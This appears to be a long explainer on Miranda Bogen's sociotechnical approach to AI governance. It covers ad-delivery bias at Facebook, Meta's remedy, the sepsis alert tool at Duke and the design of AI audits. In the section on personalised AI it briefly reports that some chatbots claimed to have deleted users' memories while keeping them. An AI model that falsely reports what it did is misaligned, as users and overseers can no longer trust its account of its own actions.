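# Miranda Bogen on sociotechnical approaches to AI governance in practice

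## What is Bogen's sociotechnical argument, and what is it based on?

Miranda Bogen has led the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) since the Lab was founded. CDT is a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. Bogen argues that the good or harm an AI system does depends on the people and institutions around it as well as on the model, so a company that tests only the model will miss part of the risk. This view is usually called a sociotechnical approach, which means studying and governing an AI system together with the people, organisations and social setting in which it works.

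Bogen came to the subject through civil rights research. She was a senior policy analyst at Upturn, a nonprofit research group, and then guided responsible AI work at Meta, Facebook's owner. There she led large efforts to measure and reduce bias in AI products, according to ITIF's *Miranda Bogen*, a think tank's speaker profile. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), a trade news profile, describes her path as "from critic to insider and back" and lists her current posts as director and chief technologist of the Lab. The Lab brings public-interest expertise to technical and policy debates about AI, on behalf of people whose lives and rights the technology affects, according to IAPP's *Miranda Bogen*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals.

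### The word "sociotechnical"

The term "sociotechnical" is older than AI policy. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace it to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns were offsetting the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and found that they had previously worked in small, stable teams, each with its own tunnel and each paid by the weight of its coal. The new machines needed many workers at once and combined everyone's output, which broke up the teams and took away the miners' pride in the work. The machines themselves were not faulty, and the researchers concluded that the owner had to treat the equipment and the miners' social arrangements as one "socio-technical system".

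The US standards agency NIST adopted the idea in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature". Chen and Metcalf complain that policymakers and companies now use the word "sociotechnical" loosely, sometimes as a synonym for "ethical" or for anything too messy to engineer. Chen and Metcalf themselves use it to mean an empirical method that complements technical analysis and does not replace it. Bogen uses the word in much the same way.

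### The argument of the 2024 guide

*Applying Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Governance in Practice* (Bogen and Winecoff, 2024), a short guide for AI teams, contains the fullest statement of the view. Amy Winecoff was a fellow at the Lab. She and Bogen wrote the guide because, in their experience, people often invoke sociotechnical considerations but rarely explain them in a way practitioners can act on.

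They start from the idea that a system's effects depend on how people and organisations use it. One team building a model to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, mapped how the tool would fit into clinical care and learned that it would succeed only with nurses' effort. Other researchers found that showing people the output of risk assessment tools changed how they might decide on government loans and bail terms. Incentives matter too, because staff responsible for long-term outcomes struggle to be heard when product teams work to short deadlines. Social conditions also shape the model itself. If a company asks workers to label household objects in photographs but offers labels only for things common in rich homes, the resulting model will probably fail in much of the world.

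Bogen and Winecoff then argue that metrics can be used to answer specific questions that someone has already thought to ask. A developer (an organisation that builds an AI model or system) can measure whether a diagnostic tool is equally accurate for several predefined groups of patients, but those figures won't show that the relationship between doctors and patients affects whether anyone adopts the tool. Similarly, a company can compare rejection rates between groups of job applicants and still not notice that the distribution of good jobs is shifting over several years. They acknowledge that qualitative methods such as interviews and observation rarely settle a specific question, but these methods are good at turning up considerations that nobody had listed.

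So risk management needs both quantitative and qualitative evidence, and people trained to gather the qualitative evidence. Bogen and Winecoff list interviews, ethnographic studies (long observation of people in their own setting), case studies and historical analysis as qualitative methods. They add that AI companies already employ sociologists, psychologists, lawyers and economists but tend to confine them to ethics, compliance or late interface testing. Most of the guide's ten recommendations are about changing that.

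The weakest step in the argument is from the limits of metrics to the need for social scientists. If metrics cover only the questions a company has already asked, the company needs some way of finding new ones. Fieldwork is one way, but so are user complaints, incident reports and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The guide does not compare these methods. It argues by example, and offers no evidence that companies with more social scientists on their product teams cause less harm. Others share Bogen's general position. In the same month, Oduro and Kneese (2024) argued in *Why the Humanities and Social Sciences Are Critical to Government Efforts* that technical assessments alone cannot govern AI, because institutions and power relations surround every real use of it.

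In one of the guide's examples, one team at a company builds a foundation model, a general-purpose model that underlies many products. Another team puts the model into products, and an interdisciplinary committee reviews proposed uses. Bogen and Winecoff say the company must make sure the right information passes between the three groups, or it will not know which safeguards a given product needs.

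Suppose the model team builds a filter for conversations about self-harm and tests it on short exchanges in English. The product team then uses the model in a homework helper that holds long conversations in several languages, and assumes that the filter came with the model. The committee approves "homework help" based on a form that covers the product's purpose but not its languages or the length of its conversations. The filter passes all its tests, then fails with a distressed fourteen-year-old an hour into a conversation in Spanish. All three groups did the job the company gave them. A test of the finished product would have caught the fault, but somebody had to know to test long conversations in Spanish, and that knowledge was split between groups that did not share it.

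### The Facebook ad study

Five years before the guide, Bogen co-wrote a paper that remains the best empirical support for this way of thinking. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on who sees an ad on Facebook. The advertiser chooses a target audience, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad by running an auction each time a slot comes up. The ad with the highest total value wins. Total value combines the bid with Facebook's predictions of how people will respond to the ad and how relevant it is to the particular user. The researchers studied this delivery stage, whereas public argument about discrimination had dealt almost entirely with the advertiser's choice of audience.

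The researchers had no access to Facebook's internal systems, so they bought ads like any other customer, spending more than $8,500. Within each experiment, they ran the ads at the same time, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and changed one feature. Facebook reported the gender of the people reached but not their race. The researchers therefore built audiences from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so they could estimate viewers' race from the region where an ad appeared.

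Budget alone made a difference. The same ad reached an audience of more than 55% men on a very low daily budget and less than 45% men on a high one, which fits the explanation that advertisers compete harder for women's attention and that cheap campaigns lose those auctions. With the budget fixed, content mattered far more. The team advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each:

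| Ad | Audience reached in the most extreme cases |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry jobs | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% female |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |

The audiences for housing ads also varied, from as little as 51% Black for some ads to more than 72% Black for others. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions the second time, so that a local preference for cheap houses, for example, would not be mistaken for a racial difference.

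Someone inspecting only the advertiser's choices would have found no problem, because the targeting was broad and identical from one ad to the next. Facebook's policy at the time was to restrict the targeting options for housing, job and credit ads. Bogen and her co-authors concluded that such limits do not address skew that arises in delivery, and that if the limits push advertisers towards larger audiences, they leave more of the selection to Facebook's algorithm.

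In a further experiment, the team found part of the cause. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. In a test on all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the "masculine" squares and about 45% for the "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook must have been classifying the images automatically and steering the ads accordingly.

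This result complicates the use of the study as a sociotechnical case. The budget effect comes from a market, so inspecting a relevance model would not reveal it. But Facebook could in principle have found the image effect with its own technical test, because that effect comes from software. The study supports examining the whole delivery system in operation, with real bids and real users. It gives less support to the guide's case for qualitative research, since its method was controlled measurement throughout. Ali and colleagues report only on their own ads and cannot say how job or housing ads behave in general. They do not call every skew wrong, though they consider skew in job and housing ads potentially discriminatory under the law.

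### What Meta changed

The study came out after the US housing department had sued Facebook, but it was part of the evidence available before Meta settled with the Justice Department in June 2022. The case was the Justice Department's first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which the Justice Department said was the maximum at the time. It also stopped using a tool that found housing audiences by their resemblance to other users, and agreed to rebuild its system for delivering housing ads.

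Bogen, by then at Meta, is a co-author of the technical account of the new system, Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people eligible to see an ad with the people to whom Facebook shows it, weighting both by impressions (single showings of an ad):

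variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If the eligible audience is half men and half women and the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. While an ad runs, the system measures the variance repeatedly and raises or lowers the ad's bid in later auctions to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. It uses aggregate counts and does not give the bidding model any individual's race or gender. In a two-week trial, the better of two versions cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. The settlement then set targets of 10% variance or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. It also provided for an outside reviewer and, as the Justice Department announced, court oversight until 27 June 2026.

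Korolova, one of Bogen's co-authors in 2019, later helped test the remedy from outside. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads with the system on and off, switching it on by labelling ordinary ads as housing ads. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the system reduced variance from above 10% to below 10%. But across all 36 pairs, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average with the system on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but the researchers tested only one such ad, and its variance stayed above 10%.

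They found a gap in the measure. It counts impressions, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times scores as perfectly balanced. This is very close to the problem with metrics that the guide warns about, and it occurred in a remedy whose technical paper Bogen had co-written.

### Personalised AI and business incentives

Bogen has since applied the argument to chatbots. In July 2025, Helen Toner published Bogen's guest essay *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* in *Rising Tide*, a newsletter on AI policy. The essay examines products that keep information about their users by storing past conversations, extracting facts from them or building profiles of likely preferences.

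In Bogen's essay, the risk comes from commercial pressure. Large language models are fairly interchangeable, so a customer can leave when a competitor releases a better one, but a chatbot that has details of the person's work, health and family quarrels is harder to leave. Companies that need capital for computing power will also look for new ways to earn money from what they know about users, such as promoting sponsored products or holding users' attention for longer. Bogen expects these pressures to operate even at companies that avoid advertising, and even if no model ever departs from human goals and no executive means harm. A person who uses one assistant for work emails, blood test results and budgeting has little control over whether health details affect its career advice.

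Evaluators usually test a model by itself or with its software tools. The hazards that concern Bogen arise when the model is combined with years of accumulated personal information, which a test on a blank account lacks.

In the essay, Bogen forecasts by analogy with social media and offers little direct evidence. She reports that when her team asked chatbots to delete memories, some said they had done so, but further questioning showed that they had kept the information. A reader who tried this with ChatGPT commented that they could not reproduce the result and asked for the transcript. Bogen's claim about incentives does not depend on that test, but it is still a prediction about how companies will behave.

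### How far the cases reach

Together, the ad study and the essay make a good case that a system can do harm through its market, its users or its owner's business model, and that a check on one component can miss that harm. They do not show that context is the main source of every AI risk, because both concern products that sort or profile people on a commercial platform, where one would expect incentives and social patterns to matter most. Bogen does not make that broader claim. Her essay mentions the worry that advanced AI systems might themselves manipulate people, and the guide still includes a role for quantitative tests.

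Other risks depend much more closely on what a model can do. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) lists headlines from one week in September 2026, including a possible attempt to use Anthropic's AI to make biological weapons and a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents. Context matters here too, since people decide who gets access and who watches for misuse. But a model that cannot give useful help with a weapon is not dangerous in that respect, regardless of its users and the incentives around it, and finding out whether it can help requires a technical test.

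Policy researchers disagree about how much AI governance should focus on the model itself. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, supporters of governing the model argue that action at training and release can reduce later misuse, while critics answer that this is infeasible, holds back useful applications and does little to prevent harm. The Facebook study's method of holding one factor fixed and varying the other could be used to argue about particular cases. In that study, a bigger budget changed who saw an ad even though the delivery system stayed the same. For a would-be weapon maker, the comparison would keep the person and the setting the same and substitute a more capable model.

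## What should developers and deployers do differently?

The 2024 guide ends with ten recommendations for developers and deployers. (A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built it.) Five cover which staff work on a system, when they join and how much influence they have. The rest cover metrics, research methods, resources, public consultation and monitoring after launch.

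### Staff and their authority

Bogen and Winecoff want companies to put people with social science and humanities training on product, AI safety and responsible AI teams. These people should join while a team is still deciding what to build, when they can help most. The company should be ready to change its plans in response to their advice, and to drop a deployment if necessary.

Three more recommendations would broaden what such staff may work on. Psychologists and user experience researchers, who usually study how people use a product's interface, should also help design its algorithms. In-house researchers should be free to ask questions beyond ease of use, including whether the company's development process is creating problems that will surface later. Managers should use social scientists to find places where a tool could help people and to challenge a project's basic assumptions.

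Social scientists in technology companies often end up isolated, so Bogen and Winecoff ask companies to let them share findings across products and with outsiders. They also ask leaders to reward these staff even when their findings force a large change of plan.

The guide cites an interview study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), as evidence that companies neglect this work. The study drew on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, all of whom did some responsible AI work that directly affected products. Fourteen did it alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Most described employers that acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

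The interviewees blamed much of this on how companies measure success. Product teams worked to short deadlines and tracked clicks, new users and revenue. Those metrics don't capture prevented harms, so staff who worked on preventing harm struggled to prove that their work mattered or to get credit for it in performance reviews. Several said that only their seniority got colleagues to listen to their concerns.

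Rakova and colleagues found their interviewees through recommendations from other interviewees, and 21 of the 26 were in the US, so the proportions do not describe the industry. The interviews are better evidence of how the work stalls than of how often it stalls. They also date from 2019, before companies added general-purpose chatbots to many of their products.

The researchers then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Bogen and Winecoff ask only that a company be prepared not to deploy, which leaves the decision with whoever already had it. A veto held by many people would stop some useful products as well as harmful ones, but if nobody has a veto, a company can hire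 social scientists, listen to them and launch anyway.

### Choosing what to measure

The guide also recommends that companies involve social scientists in choosing metrics, since companies often use these to decide whether a product is ready to launch. These metrics include guardrail metrics, which a team tracks alongside its main measure of success to catch harm that measure would miss. For example, a company that wants people to spend more time with a chatbot might also track how many lose sleep because of it.

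An experiment that Bogen and Winecoff cite shows how hard it can be to choose a good guardrail. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the US public online for *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020). Participants read profiles of either criminal defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home improvement loans. Half also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again, or that the applicant would default.

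Some participants estimated risk, while others decided whether to release or detain a defendant, or whether to approve or reject an application. Green and Chen kept these groups separate because asking the deciders about risk would have made them think about it more. They used the first group's average estimate for each defendant or applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed. This let them distinguish whether a risk score changed how risky someone seemed from whether it changed how much risk counted in the decision.

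In the loan experiment, seeing the scores lowered people's average estimate of applicants' risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. Green and Chen estimated by simulation that the better predictions alone would have cut the rejection rate to 14.9%. The actual rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the scores and 23.1% with them, because the scores also made people more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection from someone who had not seen a score and an 18.8% chance from someone who had.

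In decisions about defendants, by contrast, the scores lowered detention rates for people who seemed low-risk and raised them for people who seemed high-risk. Detention fell overall, but the change in how people weighed risk widened the detention gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points in the simulations. Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Afterwards, those who had seen the scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

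A lender that judged the loan tool by its accuracy would have called it a success. Tracking the rejection rate as a guardrail would also have reassured the lender, because the rate barely changed. To spot the problem, someone had to work out that rejections should have fallen, which takes some thought about how people react to seeing a number next to an applicant's name. This supports the guide's advice on who should choose metrics, although the evidence, as in the Facebook ad study, comes from a controlled experiment.

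The participants were not judges or loan officers, and their decisions had no real-world consequences. Green and Chen reply that studies have found many of the same biases in judges and financial professionals. The risk scores shown to participants also came without a recommended action. Courts may use tools that provide both, and a researcher quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* argues that predictions and recommendations can change decisions independently. The guide says this experiment was partly about "setting bail terms", but participants chose only between release and detention.

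### Methods, time and records

The recommendation on methods follows from the guide's argument for combining quantitative data with fieldwork. Bogen and Winecoff add that researchers should study a system in the setting where people will use it, and that records of real use can be as helpful as interviews.

Because fieldwork is slow and AI companies are in a hurry, the guide recommends that they give researchers enough time, money and freedom to influence decisions, especially for systems that affect people's rights or safety. It also recommends a written record of which methods the researchers used and how their findings changed the design, the safeguards and the impact assessment (a documented study of whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it). Bogen and Winecoff think outsiders should doubt a company's commitment to responsible development if it barely involves social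 scientists.

Four months after the guide, the same two researchers looked more closely at whether such records do any good. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and 22 publications with evidence about how people use documentation. They found four ways in which it might help:

- It can tell later users what a dataset or model is suitable for.
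- It can give separate teams a common starting point for discussion.
- It can prompt people to think about ethics.
- It can make development more careful and easier to audit.

But they found little direct evidence that documentation leads to better governance. In one study they reviewed, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. People without it often raised similar concerns when a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan. Another study found that fewer than 30% of model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model, contained evaluation results. In a third, a significant proportion of non-technical readers could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation.

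The review suggests that records are more likely to help when staff write them during development, because people later forget why they made a choice and reconstruct it badly. Staff should be able to write them in the software they already use, since people working in separate tools make more mistakes and note fewer ethical issues. They also need time and career credit for the work, because the person who writes a record is often not the person who benefits from it. Each record should suit its reader's job, since a compliance officer cannot change the code and an engineer cannot carry out a legal review. Software can fill in facts such as the size of a dataset, but a person has to explain why the team chose it.

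A company can also make certain answers on a form trigger a review, or require a safeguard before the project continues. A compulsory question about languages would have helped the committee that approved the homework helper in the earlier example. Winecoff and Bogen warn that such forms can oversimplify risks and miss any they don't list. Even so, this seems to be the most promising of their options, because the answers affect how the project proceeds. Recording a risk may otherwise change nothing. At one company they describe, staff knew that racial identity was complicated, but the company still sorted people into fixed, separate categories because of business demands.

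Bogen has since argued that documentation must cover the whole system, according to *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CADE's account of CDT's comments on a draft NIST standard. CDT also objected that the draft labelled governance "out of scope".

### Consulting the people affected

Bogen and Winecoff want companies to consult the people who will use a system, experts in the field where it will operate, and communities it may affect directly or indirectly. They favour co-design, in which users and affected people help design the system. In one of their examples, MIT researchers worked with young people from four countries to imagine inclusive robots. They also suggest asking, before building anything, whether a solution without AI would meet the need better.

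Many people cannot easily take part in consultations. The guide lists poor internet access, lack of childcare, and language and disability access among the barriers, and adds that power differences can undermine a consultation even when everyone attends. Suppose a city wants software to rank repair requests from public housing tenants, and invites the tenants to an online meeting in English on a weekday evening. Most parents of small children, people with bad connections and people who speak little English will miss it. They may also be the tenants who report the fewest repairs. If so, they would be underrepresented both at the meeting and in the past requests used to train the software, which would then rank their homes too low.

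Consultation can also backfire if participants conclude that a company has taken their time without using their ideas. If the city has already signed the contract for its ranking software, tenants can comment on the wording of the form but not on whether the city should rank requests at all. They are likely to notice, and fewer will come next time.

The guide gives social scientists the job of preventing these failures. They should work out who is missing, remove what barriers they can, present information clearly and deal with power imbalances. They should also turn participants' input into suggestions engineers can act on, and explain the technical limits to participants. Consultation should continue during building and testing, because some questions only come up then. Bogen and Winecoff also want companies to publish findings and the resulting decisions as far as they can, which would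 let participants check what became of their advice.

A company may hear from some tenants who want the neediest homes repaired first and from others who want a simple queue, and the guide has no rule for choosing between them. It also doesn't address whether a community that rejects a system outright can stop it. The company keeps the final decision, as it does with the social scientists.

### One system from design to monitoring

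The hospital sepsis project began years before the guide but illustrates most of its ten recommendations. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Sepsis Watch and introduced it at Duke University Hospital. Their case study covers two and a half years. An independently funded anthropologist studied the system in use, and the evidence includes 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observation.

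The project began with a proposal from front-line doctors in 2016. About one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died there. An earlier warning system had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Clinicians told the team that detection was only part of the problem, because most treatment failures came from poor follow-up. So the team designed most of the software's functions to track whether each patient received the right treatment in the following hours, a need that testing a prediction model for accuracy would not have revealed.

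The model recalculates every patient's risk each hour. Only about 20% of its high-risk alerts were correct, so sending them all straight to doctors could have repeated the old failure. Clinicians proposed that a specialist nurse watch the alerts on a tablet and call the emergency doctor, who would make the diagnosis. Two of these nurses helped design the system and reviewed several versions of its interface. The team also wrote a one-page sheet for staff, based on drug labels, which warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation. The sheet told staff to stop using the model if its performance got worse or if clinicians raised concerns about its use.

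After the launch, the nurses began to read each patient's full record before phoning the doctor about an alert, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. This unplanned step helped the system fit into the hospital's routine. Sendak and colleagues also saw signs that staff trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience.

For monitoring, the guide recommends keeping people who know the setting involved after launch, so that they can spot surprising effects and underestimated harms and the company can update its safeguards. At Duke, a committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders met monthly and made several changes after hearing from the first nurses to use the system. The developers stayed responsible for the system and displayed its live output on a large screen in their office.

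Patients had no direct part in any of this. Sendak and colleagues say that research ethics review and the patients' clinicians represented their interests. The case is therefore good evidence for designing a tool with the professionals who will use it, but much weaker evidence for co-design with the people it is used on.

It also doesn't establish whether patients did better, a question the team left to a registered clinical trial. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits Sepsis Watch with better compliance with treatment standards, but its supporting figures predate the launch. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a before-and-after study in two emergency departments, evaluated a different model. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after that model was introduced, though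 other changes over the same period may have contributed. Patients got antibiotics sooner in cases where nurses reported alerting the doctor, which fits the idea that nurses matter, but nurses may have been quicker to call about the clearest cases.

### Missing evidence and missing authority

The studies behind the guide support parts of it: metrics can mislead, nurses can determine whether a tool succeeds, and responsible AI staff often lack support. Showing that the advice reduces harm would require comparing companies that adopted the recommendations with similar companies that did not, and none of the studies does this.

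Such a comparison would be difficult even in medicine, which has a strong tradition of trials. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of work published up to May 2025, found that studies varied too much in design and outcome to combine. Evidence for the more technical alternatives is also limited. Ruster's 2025 review of the academic literature, *Responsible AI Practices*, quotes an earlier finding that there is little evidence that tools for turning AI principles into practice make systems easier to govern. The lack of a test is therefore no reason to prefer a software toolkit to a social scientist, but it leaves a company with little evidence for deciding how much to spend on either.

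The objection about authority is more serious. Ruster identifies four barriers to responsible AI practice:

- Developers may see their technology as neutral.
- They may lack the power to act on their concerns.
- Companies divide the work so finely that each person sees only a part.
- The organisation's culture may not value responsibility.

Ruster cites research showing that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist but struggled to get anything done about them. Some kept quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared being blacklisted or depended on their employer for a visa. If that is typical, adding more people who notice problems will help only a little.

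Ruster nevertheless favours sociotechnical methods, arguing that they can address a company's structure and purpose, which technical fixes usually cannot. This argument is about what the methods target and does not show that they succeed.

Bogen and Winecoff acknowledge that social scientists in AI companies often have "limited authority to substantively modify product roadmaps". They recommend involving these staff earlier, sharing their findings more widely and having leaders reward them when they improve a decision. These steps depend on leaders who want to hear bad news. The guide is useful where leaders are willing but don't know how to do this, though it has much less to offer staff whose leaders see them as an obstacle.

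Many companies still seem far from doing what the guide asks. Ruster cites a 2024 study of large global firms that found they rarely put responsible AI fully into practice and tended to over-engineer their principles. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, describes a similar problem with measurement in *Shaping AI transparency processes with NIST*. It complains that industry benchmarks focus too much on the model, which leaves businesses struggling to measure how their systems perform in real use.

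Duke had advantages that most of these companies lack. Its doctors had proposed the project and had the final word on every diagnosis. The US government published hospitals' compliance with sepsis treatment standards, which gave managers a reason to care. The team set targets in advance and openly discussed switching the system off if it missed them. The project made good use of the authority clinicians already had, but a sociologist who joins a software company usually starts with none.

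## How should AI systems be assessed, and when does assessment change what companies do?

A company that takes the guide's advice still has to find out whether its system harms anyone, and outsiders need a way to check. People call this work auditing, evaluation, impact assessment or red-teaming (another name for adversarial testing), often without distinguishing between them. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, sorts the activities by purpose instead. The report, which has contributions from Chinmay Deshpande, Ruchika Joshi, Evani Radiya-Dixit, Amy Winecoff and Kevin Bankston, identifies four goals:

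- Inform: find out what a system does and what risks it carries.
- Evaluate: judge whether the system, its safeguards or the company's practices are good enough.
- Communicate: make the findings clear to people who need them.
- Change: give the company a reason to behave differently.

An assessment's goal affects its method. A red-teaming exercise meant to find unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers who can use the system as they like. A few specialists with a fixed protocol may do better at testing whether one safeguard holds. Bogen also observes that nearly all these goals rest on the assumption that a company will somehow fix what an assessor finds, while proposals differ widely on what would make it do so.

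### Four ways to examine a hiring tool

Bogen places assessments on a scale by their scope of inquiry, meaning how broad or specific a question they ask.

| Scope | What the assessor examines | Why it might lead to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any effect, with no fixed list | It turns up harms nobody foresaw | Critics can call it unrigorous, and a company can steer around awkward topics |
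| Structured | A set list of harms or rights | It gives everyone the same baseline and priorities | The list may omit what matters most for this system |
| Focused | One harm, by several methods | A full account of a harm helps people manage it and argue for a remedy | Without a standard method, a company can do a poor job and say it has investigated |
| Specific | One metric or requirement | A clear result can trigger a fix, a penalty or a ban | It detects nothing outside the metric, and the pass mark may mean little |

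Suppose a vendor sells software that scores applicants' recorded video interviews and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. Assessors doing an exploratory assessment might begin by talking to applicants, recruiters and people who abandoned their applications. They could discover problems nobody had suspected, such as that people who stammer tend to give up at the recording stage, or that recruiters no longer open the files of low scorers. But these conversations take time, and an employer that dislikes the findings can say that a dozen conversations are too few to prove anything.

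For a structured assessment, the team would work through an existing list, such as the US government's 2024 categories of AI use that affect people's rights. An entry on privacy would prompt the team to ask how long the vendor keeps the recordings, and one on equal access to employment would prompt it to check for discrimination. But the team might not discover the recruiters' unopened files by working through the list.

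Impact assessments often take this structured form. The EU's AI Act provides for one that compares a high-risk system's likely harms with the rights in the EU's charter. Under the more detailed Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2023 US bill that never became law, a company would compare the new system with the process it replaced, consult the people affected, record the expected harms and benefits, keep testing the system's performance for different groups, and try to reduce any serious harm it thought likely. Comparing the interview tool with the process it replaced matters because human interviewers discriminate too. A company that skips the final step can describe a harm accurately without doing anything to reduce it.

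A focused assessment would study a single problem, such as discrimination against Black applicants, by several methods. The team might check whose interviews the vendor used to train the model, watch how recruiters treat borderline scores, and talk to people the tool rejected. The team could then explain a disparity as well as measure it.

A specific assessment reduces the question to a number. In US employment cases, the usual one is the adverse impact ratio:

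ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the tool selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 48 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 0.625, below the usual rule of thumb of 0.8. The tool would need to select at least 39 people from the first group to pass.

Measuring an AI system's errors can lead companies to reduce them. In the Gender Shades study, researchers measured how often commercial face analysis software got people's gender wrong, by skin tone and gender. They credit their choice of a clear metric with persuading three major providers to substantially reduce the gaps in error rates between groups.

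### What the ratio misses

The ratio covers only people who reach the tool. It may leave out applicants who gave up at the recording stage, and it leaves out people who never saw the job advert, a real possibility given how Facebook delivered job ads in the 2019 study. If the tool selects 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 50 of 100 from another, the ratio is 1.0, but the second group gets ten times as many places.

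A single year's ratio can also miss a slow shift in who gets good jobs, which the guide warns about. An employer could select both groups at the same overall rate but send one mostly to warehouse shifts and the other to management training. Several years later, nearly all its managers would come from the second group. If many employers buy the same tool, they may all reject the same low-scoring applicant, and no single employer's figures would show this.

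The ratio also does not measure how well the tool picks staff. A tool that chose by lottery would score close to 1.0 with enough applicants. With few applicants, the result can depend on one person. If a tool selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 5 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.6, and selecting one more person from the first group raises it to 0.8.

Bogen therefore argues that specific tests must not replace broader inquiry. Once a number matters, a company also has a reason to improve the number without fixing the cause. For example, the employer with the ratio of 0.625 could pass nine more people to the recruiter and hire none of them. Exploratory work should help choose the metrics, and assessors who run specific tests should report any problems they notice that the tests don't cover. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites several studies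 of auditing that also find that too little effort goes into discovering harms.

Bogen wants assessors to use specific tests and to set the acceptable range of results before running them, because afterwards they can explain away a bad result. Even when a test is precise, companies and assessors can deadlock over it. The lending company Upstart and its outside monitor could not agree on how to handle statistical uncertainty when they looked for a less discriminatory but equally accurate model.

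### Who does the assessing

Bogen's other scale is degree of independence, or how little control the assessed organisation has over the questions asked, the assessors' access and the published findings. At the low end, a company's own staff assess its systems. They know the technology and can examine it before launch, but research Bogen cites found that companies often fail to act on bad internal results. Outsiders who work with the company's agreement, usually under contract, are in the middle. Journalists, academics and campaigners who investigate without permission are at the high end. They can publish what they like, but usually have to wait for the launch and work from the system's outputs.

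Two audits of hiring software show how much contract terms matter. HireVue, which sells video interview assessments, hired the auditing company ORCAA. HireVue released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording of the findings. When academics audited another hiring company, pymetrics, they published their contract, protocol and budget. Pymetrics paid through a grant to the academics' university before receiving the results, and it could not edit or suppress the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest.

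Both audits count as moderately independent in Bogen's report, so the category is rather wide. Payment, access and control over publication can vary separately, which a single scale doesn't show. Bogen's suggestions for strengthening independence are more useful than the scale because each addresses a particular kind of pressure. They include payment that does not depend on the findings, protection for whistleblowers, more competition among auditors, and limits on auditors selling other services to companies they audit.

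### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and effective in 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The auditor must have had no part in building or using the tool and no financial interest in the company. Employers must publish the impact ratios by race and sex and notify candidates, and penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

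Local Law 144 requires an audit but no particular result, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool without violating the law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

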